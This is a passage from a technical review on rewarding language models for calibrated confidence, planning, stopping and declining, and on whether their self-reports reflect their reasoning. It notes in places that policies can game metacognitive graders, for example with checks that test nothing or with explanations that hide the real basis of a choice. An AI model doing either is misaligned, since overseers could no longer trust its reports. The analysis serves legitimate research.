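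Damani and colleagues tried a simpler separation, with less favourable results. After outcome-only training, they trained only the policy's analysis and confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, as good as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC only 0.53. They suspect that outcome-only training leaves a poor starting point for learning confidence, and that learning to answer and to estimate confidence together helps. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also trains both together, so the two results are compatible.

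Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, show how to pursue both goals with a single objective. They measure confidence by the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, not by a number the policy states. As GRPO raised accuracy, it made this measure worse at ranking right rollouts above wrong ones for the same question. They explain this by rewriting GRPO's update as a sum over pairs of right and wrong rollouts. For each pair, the update raises the right rollout's probability and lowers the wrong one's with the same strength, even when the right one is already far more probable.

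Their method varies the force. If *t* is the log-probability of the right rollout minus that of the wrong one, the force is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(*t*/*τ*))

where *τ* sets how quickly it declines. With *τ* = 1, the value is 0.88 when the wrong rollout leads by 2 and 0.12 when the right one does, so training concentrates on confident errors. The method also ignores right answers that the original model finds improbable, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that it finds probable, since these may contain only a small slip. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, calibration improved by up to 15% over GRPO, with accuracy similar or better. Wang and colleagues describe the harm from GRPO as inevitable, but their theorem shows only that GRPO does not guarantee a good ranking. The measured decline has to support the stronger claim.

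### Confidence targets from entropy

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, take the separation further by fixing the answers before they train the confidence. They also replace the right-or-wrong verdict with a finer target. For each question, the original model answers several times, and a program turns the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. A matrix of the similarities between these vectors has eigenvalues *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and the entropy is

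−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they divide evenly into two unrelated meanings, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. A logistic curve, fitted to questions with known answers, converts the entropy into a probability of error. During training, the reward increases as the policy's stated uncertainty approaches this probability, and stops increasing once the two are within 0.05 of each other.

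On a mixture of two factual question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.072 after this training and 0.157 after training on the Brier score alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version had trained on, the ECEs were 0.03 and 0.33. AUROC was about the same for both methods, so the entropy targets improved the policy's calibration but not its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

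The comparison may have been unfair to the Brier score. Because the answers were fixed, all the rollouts in a group were scored against the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence in this situation. If Jenane and colleagues used standard GRPO, this could explain part of the gap. The entropy target would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on whether a particular answer is right.

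Entropy targets also fail when a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question. The entropy is then zero, so the target is the lowest uncertainty available. Training would teach the policy to be confident in these consistent errors, which are the hardest to notice.

### Confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, the method that Lee and Lee propose, asks the policy for two numbers, its confidence *a* in the answer and its confidence *r* in the reasoning. It starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts a further penalty:

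- *λ*₁(*a* − *r*)² if the answer is right
- *λ*₂*r*² if the answer is wrong

The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the size of the penalties. The penalties are meant to make the policy state high confidence in an answer only when it also has high confidence in the steps that led to it.

RL-ARC lost less accuracy in mathematics than RLCR did, relative to outcome-only training. The Llama model scored 59.5% after outcome-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9%, 54.8% and 56.5%. RL-ARC also had lower ECE than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, at 0.16 instead of 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.19 instead of 0.28 for the Llama model. But its AUROC on those tasks was the same as RLCR's for these two models, and rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B.

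RL-ARC may mostly have made the policy less confident across the board, which would explain the lower ECE and nearly identical AUROC. The reward encourages this because it is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating 54% confidence in the answer and 32% in the reasoning. A deliberate bias towards low confidence helps where models are overconfident, as they mostly were in these tests, but it would hurt on a dataset like CommonsenseQA.

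The reward also does not measure whether the reasoning is sound. Both penalties depend on the final answer and the policy's own numbers, so a correct answer reached through faulty steps counts as a success. Lee and Lee used another language model to judge the reasoning afterwards and found that confidence in the reasoning had become better calibrated, but they caution that this judge makes mistakes.

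The results of testing each penalty separately are hard to reconcile with the theory. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the best strategy is to state zero confidence in all reasoning and leave the confidence in answers unchanged. Yet training with only this penalty gave the lowest ECE of any version, 0.15. Perhaps the policy tends to give similar values for the two confidences, so lowering one also lowers the other.

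### Calibration of frontier models

The largest commercial models are better calibrated than these small ones, at least on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes the following results for models from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT). The last column is the Brier score each model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
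|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first three models clearly had some ability to recognize their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than always reporting 69%, and the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, was considerably worse than a constant. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

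Newer models show a similar spread in calibration. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on 15 text-labelling tasks. Three Claude models had a median expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.066 and 0.075, while the other 16 models had medians above 0.157.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests question answering by AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In the easier of two conditions, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence values. These results don't show whether any developer used a calibration reward, and they can't show whether models are improving over time because the tasks differ.

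### Finding errors without removing them

A calibration reward makes errors easier to find but not necessarily rarer. On HotpotQA, the RLCR policy was wrong on 37.9% of the questions and the outcome-only policy on 37.0%, but RLCR's wrong answers tended to have lower confidence.

On a SimpleQA question about who won an oceanography award in 2018, both policies gave a wrong name. The outcome-only policy gave 100% confidence, while the RLCR policy wrote that its candidate was not well known in the field and gave 25%. A user who checked every answer with confidence below 50% would have caught only the RLCR policy's error.

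Confidence can also improve accuracy if a program uses it to choose among several attempts. Suppose a policy answers a question five times. Three attempts give answer A with 30% confidence each, and two give answer B with 60% each. A majority vote picks A, but if each vote is weighted by its confidence, B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Damani and colleagues found that this weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote on average across seven datasets, and more accurate than picking the single most confident answer. They plot these gains but don't give exact numbers.

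The same repeated attempts show how consistent the policy's confidence levels are with each other. If only one answer can be right, the confidence in all the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR policy's total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the policy could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

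## Rewarding decisions to plan, check, stop or decline

A policy can state low confidence in an answer and still give it. Calibration rewards don't prevent this, because they score the stated confidence and not what the policy does about it. Several groups have therefore trained models to plan, revise their work, stop at a sensible point or decline to answer. Some reward these decisions directly, while others reward only the final answer, which encourages good decisions if they lead to more correct answers. The strongest results for a direct reward come from simulated games, where a program can calculate whether the evidence justified a decision.

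### The gap between knowing and acting

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in nine models. They gave each model 100 problems involving text, code or images. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of success from 0 to 1, and after answering, it rated its confidence on the same scale. The confidence ratings had an AUROC above 0.6 in all nine models, including 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.87 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, so they helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

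The researchers then compared how long each model reasoned on the problems where it was most and least confident. Several open models wrote more when they were confident, although a model that acts on its doubts might be expected to reason for longer when it is unsure. The three Anthropic models often wrote less when confident, which is closer to sensible behaviour, so the paper's title is too general to describe them accurately.

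Length is also an imperfect measure of control. The second number comes after the reasoning, so it can't have influenced the length of that attempt. And low confidence isn't always a reason to keep working, because some problems are too hard for a model to solve even with more effort.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, ran a cleaner test on agents, which are models that act in an environment one step at a time. In one game, one of four cups hides a red cylinder, and the agent can lift cups before it names one. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible. The prompt tells it to answer only once the evidence identifies the right cup. The paper tested three untrained open models. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had just listed several possible answers, it answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time,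 depending on the model and the set of games. This test is cleaner because the model assesses itself just before it decides, and on these turns it clearly should have kept looking.

Evidence on the largest models is mixed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can use their own confidence strategically, without relying on self-reports. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of this ability. In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 frontier models and 460 people on monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. A model's accuracy did not predict how well it did on these tasks, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors.

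A separate program can close part of the gap without training the model. Cao and colleagues fitted a small classifier that used Sonnet 4.6's two numbers to predict whether its answer was right. If the classifier predicted success, the program accepted the answer. Otherwise it requested another attempt, showing the model its earlier answers and stated doubts but not its earlier reasoning. A fresh copy of the model then chose among the attempts. On 1,859 new questions, this method raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It used an average of 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and combining them scored 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question.

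The contribution of the confidence numbers is less clear. In a test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The numbers did help the program decide when to stop, since the first attempts it accepted were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% under random retries. But the model still had not learned to turn confidence into a decision, which the program did for it.

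### Planning and revising

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, divide the work between two copies of the same model. A planning agent reads the question *x* and writes a plan *m*. A solving agent reads both and writes the solution *y*. The probability of a given plan and solution is

π_plan(*m* | *x*) × π_solve(*y* | *x*, *m*)

Training alternates between the two agents, updating one while holding the other fixed. Each agent's reward depends on whether the final answer is right, with additional terms for correct formatting.

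ReMA therefore rewards a plan more than other plans only if the solver does better with it, and never scores the plan itself. This avoids a weakness of MaR's regulation reward, which can give full marks for following a vague or bad plan, and it doesn't require a grader to judge the planning. But the signal is noisy. If the solver makes a slip, even a good plan gets no reward for correctness, while a useless plan gets the full amount if the solver ignores it and answers correctly.

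Wan and colleagues compared ReMA with ordinary outcome-only training and with a single model that writes a plan before its solution. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No training | Outcome-only training | One model plans and solves | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.1% | 25.5% | 25.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
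| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 53.1% |

ReMA has the highest average for every model, but its lead depends heavily on the two smallest benchmarks, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. Qwen2.5-7B solved six AIME problems with ReMA and two with outcome-only training, a difference of 13 points in its AIME score. On the other five benchmarks, ReMA averaged 0.5 points below outcome-only training for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7 below for Llama-3-8B, but 1.6 above for Llama-3.1-8B. On judging which of two responses was better, ReMA averaged 0.9 points above outcome-only training for one model and 0.9 below for another. These results offer little support for training a separate planner on the final answer alone.

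A planner trained this way can also learn to avoid planning. In one experiment, the planner had to choose between splitting a problem into parts, rewriting it more simply and leaving it alone, and then write the corresponding text in a strict format. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon settled on leaving problems alone, which avoided penalties for formatting errors. One with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Wan and colleagues also let the agents exchange several messages per problem. Accuracy on the training questions rose from about 55% to 70%, but under some limits on the length and number of messages, the agents began to produce repetitive or empty responses.

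Outcome-only training can't use problems that a weak policy always fails. In *Learning from Cognition*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose Cog-Rethinker, a method that uses planning and revision to make these problems useful for training. It first prompts the policy to break such a problem into subproblems, and also prompts it to refine its answer using its earlier wrong solutions. The policy then learns to imitate the correct solutions from these two stages. Sun and colleagues report better results in mathematics than their baselines and faster learning. *Cog-Rethinker* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the method needed fewer samples, especially for weak models.

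Cog-Rethinker doesn't reward the decision to decompose or revise either. The training program makes that decision after comparing the policy's answers with the answer key. A deployed model has no key, so it would have to recognize that its approach was failing. Imitating successful solutions may teach it how to split up a problem but not when. *SCOPE-RL*, which gives policies sub-questions after they fail most of their attempts, has the same limitation.

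*MR-Align* (2025) comes closer to rewarding regulation itself. It addresses factual questions where a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but fails to give it in the final response. A language model labels the steps in the reasoning, and the method uses good responses to estimate how likely each kind of step is to follow another. It then adjusts the advantage to favour similar sequences. This rewards reasoning that resembles successful reasoning, whether or not the decisions in it are good. If good responses usually contain a check before the answer, a policy could earn credit for a check that tests nothing. A different labelling model might also introduce its own biases, according to the paper, and the experiments only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters.

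### Deciding when to stop

Stopping is easier to reward than planning because the trade-off is simpler. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens carries a penalty of 0.02. A policy with an 80% chance of being right should stop if another 2,000 tokens would raise that only to 83%, since it would gain 0.03 and lose 0.04. At 40%, it should continue if the same number of tokens would raise its chance to 55%. At 5%, it should stop if they would raise its chance only to 6%. The decision depends on how much further work would improve the policy's chance of being right, and not directly on how confident it is now. Outcome-only training has no token penalty, so a policy has no reason to stop while further work might help at all.

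Rewarding progress can teach a policy which steps are worth taking. In the game with four cups, the right cup starts with a probability of 1/4. Lifting one wrong cup raises this to 1/3, and lifting another raises it to 1/2. A third lift raises it to 1, whichever of the two remaining cups the agent chooses. If each step earns the increase in probability, the three lifts earn 0.08, 0.17 and 0.50, while lifting the same cup twice earns nothing the second time. Sin and colleagues cite two earlier methods, CURIO and ECHO, that reward each turn of an interaction for improving a belief about something hidden. A progress reward still needs a penalty for each step, because otherwise the policy has no reason to stop taking useless steps.

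MERA, by Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, rewards decisions about stopping without measuring progress or computation used. The policy alternates between reasoning sections and control sections, which assess the reasoning so far and recommend continuing, backtracking or stopping. To create examples, the researchers interrupted a model's reasoning on about 5,000 mathematics problems at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, wrote a control section at each interruption, and the original model then continued. The policy first learned to imitate these examples.

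In the second stage, the reward for a control section is

reward = similarity to a reference control section + correct format

MERA rewards regulation itself, but the reward depends on how similar GPT-4o judges the policy's words to be to a reference response. The update changes the probabilities of the control tokens only, so the signal isn't diluted across thousands of reasoning tokens. If the reference contains a decision to stop too early, the policy gets a high reward for matching it. The reward formula includes neither the correctness of the final answer nor the number of tokens.

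The method nevertheless made responses both shorter and more accurate. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with five responses to each question, for models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after MERA | Tokens before | Tokens after MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 58.6% | 62.4% | 8,379 | 4,862 |
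| 7 billion | 71.2% | 76.0% | 7,488 | 4,680 |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 79.8% | 7,316 | 3,864 |

Imitation accounts for much of this. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the first stage alone raised accuracy to 73.2% and cut the average response to 5,580 tokens, about two-thirds of the total saving. Adding ordinary GRPO after that stage gave 74.7% accuracy and 6,078 tokens, while adding the control reward instead gave 76.0% and 4,680 tokens. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the control reward therefore affected length more than accuracy, which was 1.3 points higher.

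Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from the token limits, which were 16,384 for AIME and 8,192 for the other benchmarks. On AMC 2023, the original 14-billion-parameter model averaged 7,925 tokens, so many of its responses must have come close to the limit or reached it. A model that reasons more briefly is more likely to finish within the limit, even if its reasoning is no better. That is an advantage when tokens are limited, but with a higher limit the original model might have closed part of the gap.

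On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model also went from 44 control sentences per response to 17, while their average length rose from 15 tokens to 37. Responses became shorter outside mathematics too. On 100 law questions, the average response fell from 1,528 tokens to 814, and accuracy rose from 23.5% to 25.7%, a difference of about two questions.

### Comparing the decision with the evidence

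Sin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), rewards an agent for continuing until it has enough evidence and then answering. It uses a simulator that is given the rules of the game and every possible hidden answer. After each observation, the simulator rules out the answers that no longer fit and computes the exact probability of each remaining one. A teacher program uses these probabilities to look ahead and estimate the value of every available action. The agent's reward is based on the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take the same action.

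Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting either remaining cup earns a reward of 0. Naming either one earns −7.42, even if the guess is right. A grader given the cylinder's location might reward a lucky guess, just as an outcome reward does. RLVB also values later answers slightly less than earlier ones, so an unnecessary step is penalized, but far less than answering too soon. The agent samples several turns at the same point in the game, and training reinforces those that score above the average.

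The researchers trained three vision-language models (which accept images as well as text) with 4 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on new rounds of the training games and on two sets of unfamiliar tasks. RLVB raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test set, by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models. About 4 of those points came from having the model write down the remaining possibilities before acting. GRPO with an outcome reward lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several possible answers, the trained agents committed to one only 0.1% to 2.2% of the time.

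Almost all of the improvement came from waiting for more evidence. Sin and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from answering with more evidence and how much came from answering better with the same evidence. The first contributed +26.7 points on the training games and +15.8 and +31.8 on the two unfamiliar sets. The second contributed −8.5, −2.8 and +0.3 points, respectively. The trained agents did not choose more informative steps or interpret evidence better, but they stopped acting against their own stated uncertainty.

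Another version of the experiment tested whether rewarding accurate self-assessment was enough. When the reward scored only the line listing the possible answers, a 4-billion-parameter model got 24.6% on the training games, about the same as its 24.5% without training. Its scores on the two unfamiliar sets fell from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%. A run with the same amount of data and a reward for the action reached 35.3% on the training games and 23.9% and 55.5% on the unfamiliar sets. This is one model, and the version that scored only the line also omitted a rule for filtering out bad actions, but the differences are large. They suggest that teaching a model to describe its uncertainty does not by itself teach it to act on that uncertainty.

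Rewarding the line as well as the action didn't help either, probably because the same model then acted on its line even when the line was premature. When the line named a single possibility, the model answered 98% of the time if the evidence left only one answer, and 95% of the time if it still left several. The line was premature about half the time. With a reward for the action alone, and more training data, the figures were 66% and 32%, so the model was less likely to act on its own conclusions, especially when they were unjustified.

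Despite this caution, the trained agents still usually answered too early on Pro-Worlds, a set of visual puzzles that allow at most 35 moves. The teacher needed 14.7 moves on average to solve a game. The trained agents took 29 to 34, yet 84% to 90% of their answers came before the evidence was sufficient. They had largely learned to keep going, which helps agents that usually stop too soon but would waste effort in agents that don't. RLVB also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer during training, though the trained agents improved on tasks without one. Such a simulator would be hard to build for a mathematical proof or a medical case, where nobody can calculate exactly how much of the question a half-finished argument has settled.

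### When declining pays

A policy that has stopped working on a problem can still choose not to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −*c* and declining earns 0. If the policy's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is greater than 0 only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *c* = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when *c* = 1 and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when *c* = 3. With *c* = 0, as in outcome-only training, the threshold is 0 and the policy should always guess.

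A designer can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. If a policy should answer only above probability *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 for a threshold of 90%. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system, which may need to say it doesn't know when evidence conflicts or important patient information is missing, so that a clinician reviews the case. A quiz game could use a much lower threshold because its errors do little harm.

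RLCR's calibration reward doesn't create such a threshold, because an honest answer never earns less on average than the reward of 0 for declining. It therefore encourages a policy to give every answer it can and attach a warning to the doubtful ones. This suits users who read the warnings, but a penalty for errors is more useful when users would ignore them.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about exams that give no marks for a blank also follows from the formula, since these exams set *c* to 0. If one model answers all 100 questions and gets 55 right and 45 wrong, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 40, the first model wins on accuracy alone. With *c* = 1, the first model scores 10 and the second scores 40. With *c* = 3, they score −80 and 20. The second model wins whenever *c* is above 1/7, so even a small penalty reverses the ranking. Evaluations need to report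 accuracy, errors and abstentions separately, because a single score depends on a choice of *c* that readers may not share.

*TruthRL* (2025) applies this idea in training, with *c* = 1. It uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This reward kept abstention at a meaningful level, while a binary reward soon drove it to nearly zero.

GRPO compares each response with its group, so it might seem to distort the threshold. In fact it preserves it. Declining has a positive advantage when the group's average reward is below 0, and that happens when the share of attempted answers that are right is below *c*/(1 + *c*). Here are two groups of eight with *c* = 1:

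| Group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of declining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 declined | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 declined | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |

In the first group, training reinforces both the rare right answer and the decision to decline. In the second, it discourages declining because the policy usually gets this question right. Similarly, *TruthRL* reports that abstention became less common during training in groups that contained at least one correct answer, and more common in groups where abstaining had the advantage.

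### Declining too often

A penalty for errors can make a policy decline questions it could have learned to answer. At the start of training, a weak policy may be below the threshold on most questions, so declining has a higher expected reward than answering. Once all eight responses to a question are refusals, the question contributes nothing to training, even if the policy has since become able to solve it. The policy that Damani and colleagues trained with the logarithmic score gave up on their guessing game in a similar way.

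The pattern that *TruthRL* reports partly addresses this worry, because its reward discourages abstention on questions that the policy can often solve. But this only works while some responses still attempt an answer. A designer could preserve those attempts by starting with a small penalty and raising it once the policy has learned what it can. The risk also grows with *c*. At *c* = 3, declining has a positive advantage even in a group where two-thirds of the attempted answers are right.

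Sin and colleagues' results show that agents can improve while leaving more questions unanswered. The games had no option to decline, so an unanswered question was an episode the agent never finished. Both versions of each model wrote down the remaining possibilities before acting. The table combines all three test sets, and its last column gives the score per 100 episodes with *c* = 1.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score |
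|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 37.8% | 61.0% | 1.3% | −23.2 |
| | RLVB | 48.5% | 40.8% | 10.6% | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | none | 23.5% | 74.6% | 1.9% | −51.1 |
| | RLVB | 44.1% | 46.5% | 9.4% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 26.8% | 72.2% | 1.0% | −45.4 |
| | RLVB | 42.3% | 48.5% | 9.2% | −6.2 |

Unanswered episodes rose by 8 to 9 points, but right answers rose by 11 to 21 points, so the agents did not reduce their errors merely by failing to answer. Even so, two of the three trained agents would have scored higher at *c* = 1 if they had never answered, and all three would have at *c* = 3. Agents that can wait for evidence would still benefit from an option to decline when the evidence doesn't arrive.

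Before declining, a policy should also consider whether more work would help. In Cao and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet 4.6, accuracy on questions with medium confidence after the first attempt rose from 36% to 55% once the program could ask for more attempts. With *c* = 1, answering these questions would have been worth −0.28 on average after one attempt but +0.10 after the extra ones. A policy that declined them immediately would have avoided many errors but missed correct answers that more attempts could find. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose even more, from 16% to 42%, but remained below the 50% threshold. Declining them would still have been the best decision on average, and the extra attempts would only have used more compute.

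## Whether graded self-reports show how the model reasons

Rewards for plans, lists of facts and stated confidence all score what the policy writes, so a policy that earns a higher metacognitive score may have become better at monitoring itself, or only better at writing text that resembles self-monitoring. How well a score reflects the model's reasoning depends on whether the written reasoning affects the answer, whether the self-report draws on information inside the model, and whether a policy can satisfy the grader without the skill. On current evidence, a good score is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, although the stated confidence can still be useful.

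### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model can write out a derivation after it has in effect settled on an answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the multiple-choice examples in the prompt always listed the correct answer first. The models learned to choose the first option, but they generally gave other reasons when they explained their choices. A grader could easily find such an explanation relevant, orderly and consistent with a plan.

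Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how training affects this. Their main measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). A program cuts off the reasoning after *k* tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability *p*ₖ of the answer it originally gave. It compares this with *p*_T, the probability after all *T* tokens of reasoning, and averages over the cuts:

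CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Lanham and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2023, altering parts of a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed.

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 95% after the full reasoning. If the probability was already 95% at the first cut and stayed there, CIR is 0. If it stayed at 10% for the first four-fifths of the reasoning and then jumped to 95%, CIR is 0.34, compared with 0.09 if the jump came after one-fifth.

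CIR therefore measures how late the answer becomes settled. If a policy finds an answer and then uses the same number of tokens again to confirm it, its CIR is half that of a policy that stops as soon as it finds the answer. This is a problem for studying metacognition, because a low value can mean either that the reasoning was for show or that the model checked its work and found no error.

Yu and colleagues also measured the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer removed and guesses the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two guesses match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still lead a reader to the same answer, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

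The researchers used outcome-only rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and intersections, and both measures rose. On a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague outline of the operations.

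To test whether the model needed its reasoning, they repeated the training with a prompt that forced it to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the measures detect something real, despite the problem with checking.

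The results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and no earlier training in long reasoning, and many of the tasks could be solved without it. Contest mathematics is probably harder to solve that way. Still, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, so better answers alone are weak evidence that a model has started to rely on its written reasoning.

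Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve CIR and SR. In one, they trained the model to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed, before applying outcome-only training. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. Without the explanations, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 explanations per run, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. The runs with more explanations also finished with higher accuracy, roughly 50% to 63%.

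They also added CIR or SR to the correctness reward, with equal weight and no outside explanations. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, so the model came to depend more on its reasoning, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the correctness reward alone. On tasks the model had almost never solved before training, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it carries no information about how to do the task.

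These findings bear on MaR's regulation reward. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning does not always carry through to its answer, and give this as a reason to reward consistency with the plan. But the text can match the plan either because the policy used the plan to find the answer, or because it wrote the plan to fit an answer that was already likely. Cutting off rollouts just before and just after the plan, and comparing the probability of the eventual answer at each point, would help to tell these apart, but Chen and colleagues report no such test. If the policy already gives its eventual answer a probability of 95% before writing the plan, the plan had little effect on the answer.

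### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Even if the reasoning does affect the answer, an outsider might be able to work out everything inside the model that a statement such as "I am 60% sure" depends on. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour, while others must infer it from her expression or words. They count a language model's access to information as privileged only if the information is in the model's internal states and nobody could reliably recover it from the model's inputs and outputs.

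A common test compares how well model A predicts its own behaviour with how well model B, given the same evidence, predicts A's behaviour. If A does better, it may be using information that B lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained on records of its own behaviour predicted its responses to hypothetical questions more accurately than a second model trained on the same records, and its predictions were better calibrated.

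Some apparent successes disappear in this comparison. A model can often report correctly whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares these reports with guesses by other models that saw only the prompt and the resulting sentence. As Aoki and colleagues summarize the findings, the other models could infer the temperature too, and the model had no advantage in judging its own. The model based its reports on style, so when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

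For calibration rewards, the relevant prediction is whether an answer is right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. When the predictor could see the response, Qwen's predictions were more accurate than Llama's for both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU correctly and Llama 78.3%. They then hid the response to make knowing the right answer less of an advantage. Qwen's predictions of Llama's correctness were still slightly more accurate than Llama's own, at 78.2% compared with 77.6%.

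A record of a model's past results helped predict whether its answers were correct more than being that model did. A single copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the right and wrong answers of eight models, predicted their correctness better than eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. The average gain was 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. The shared predictor transferred well to models it had not seen, but less well to new datasets.

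RLCR gives a policy a similar record, because it scores thousands of the policy's own answers as right or wrong. The policy could learn from these scores which kinds of question it tends to miss, and reach a low ECE without detecting anything about the reasoning it has just done. A well-calibrated 60% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the state of the model, though it would still help a user decide which answers to check.

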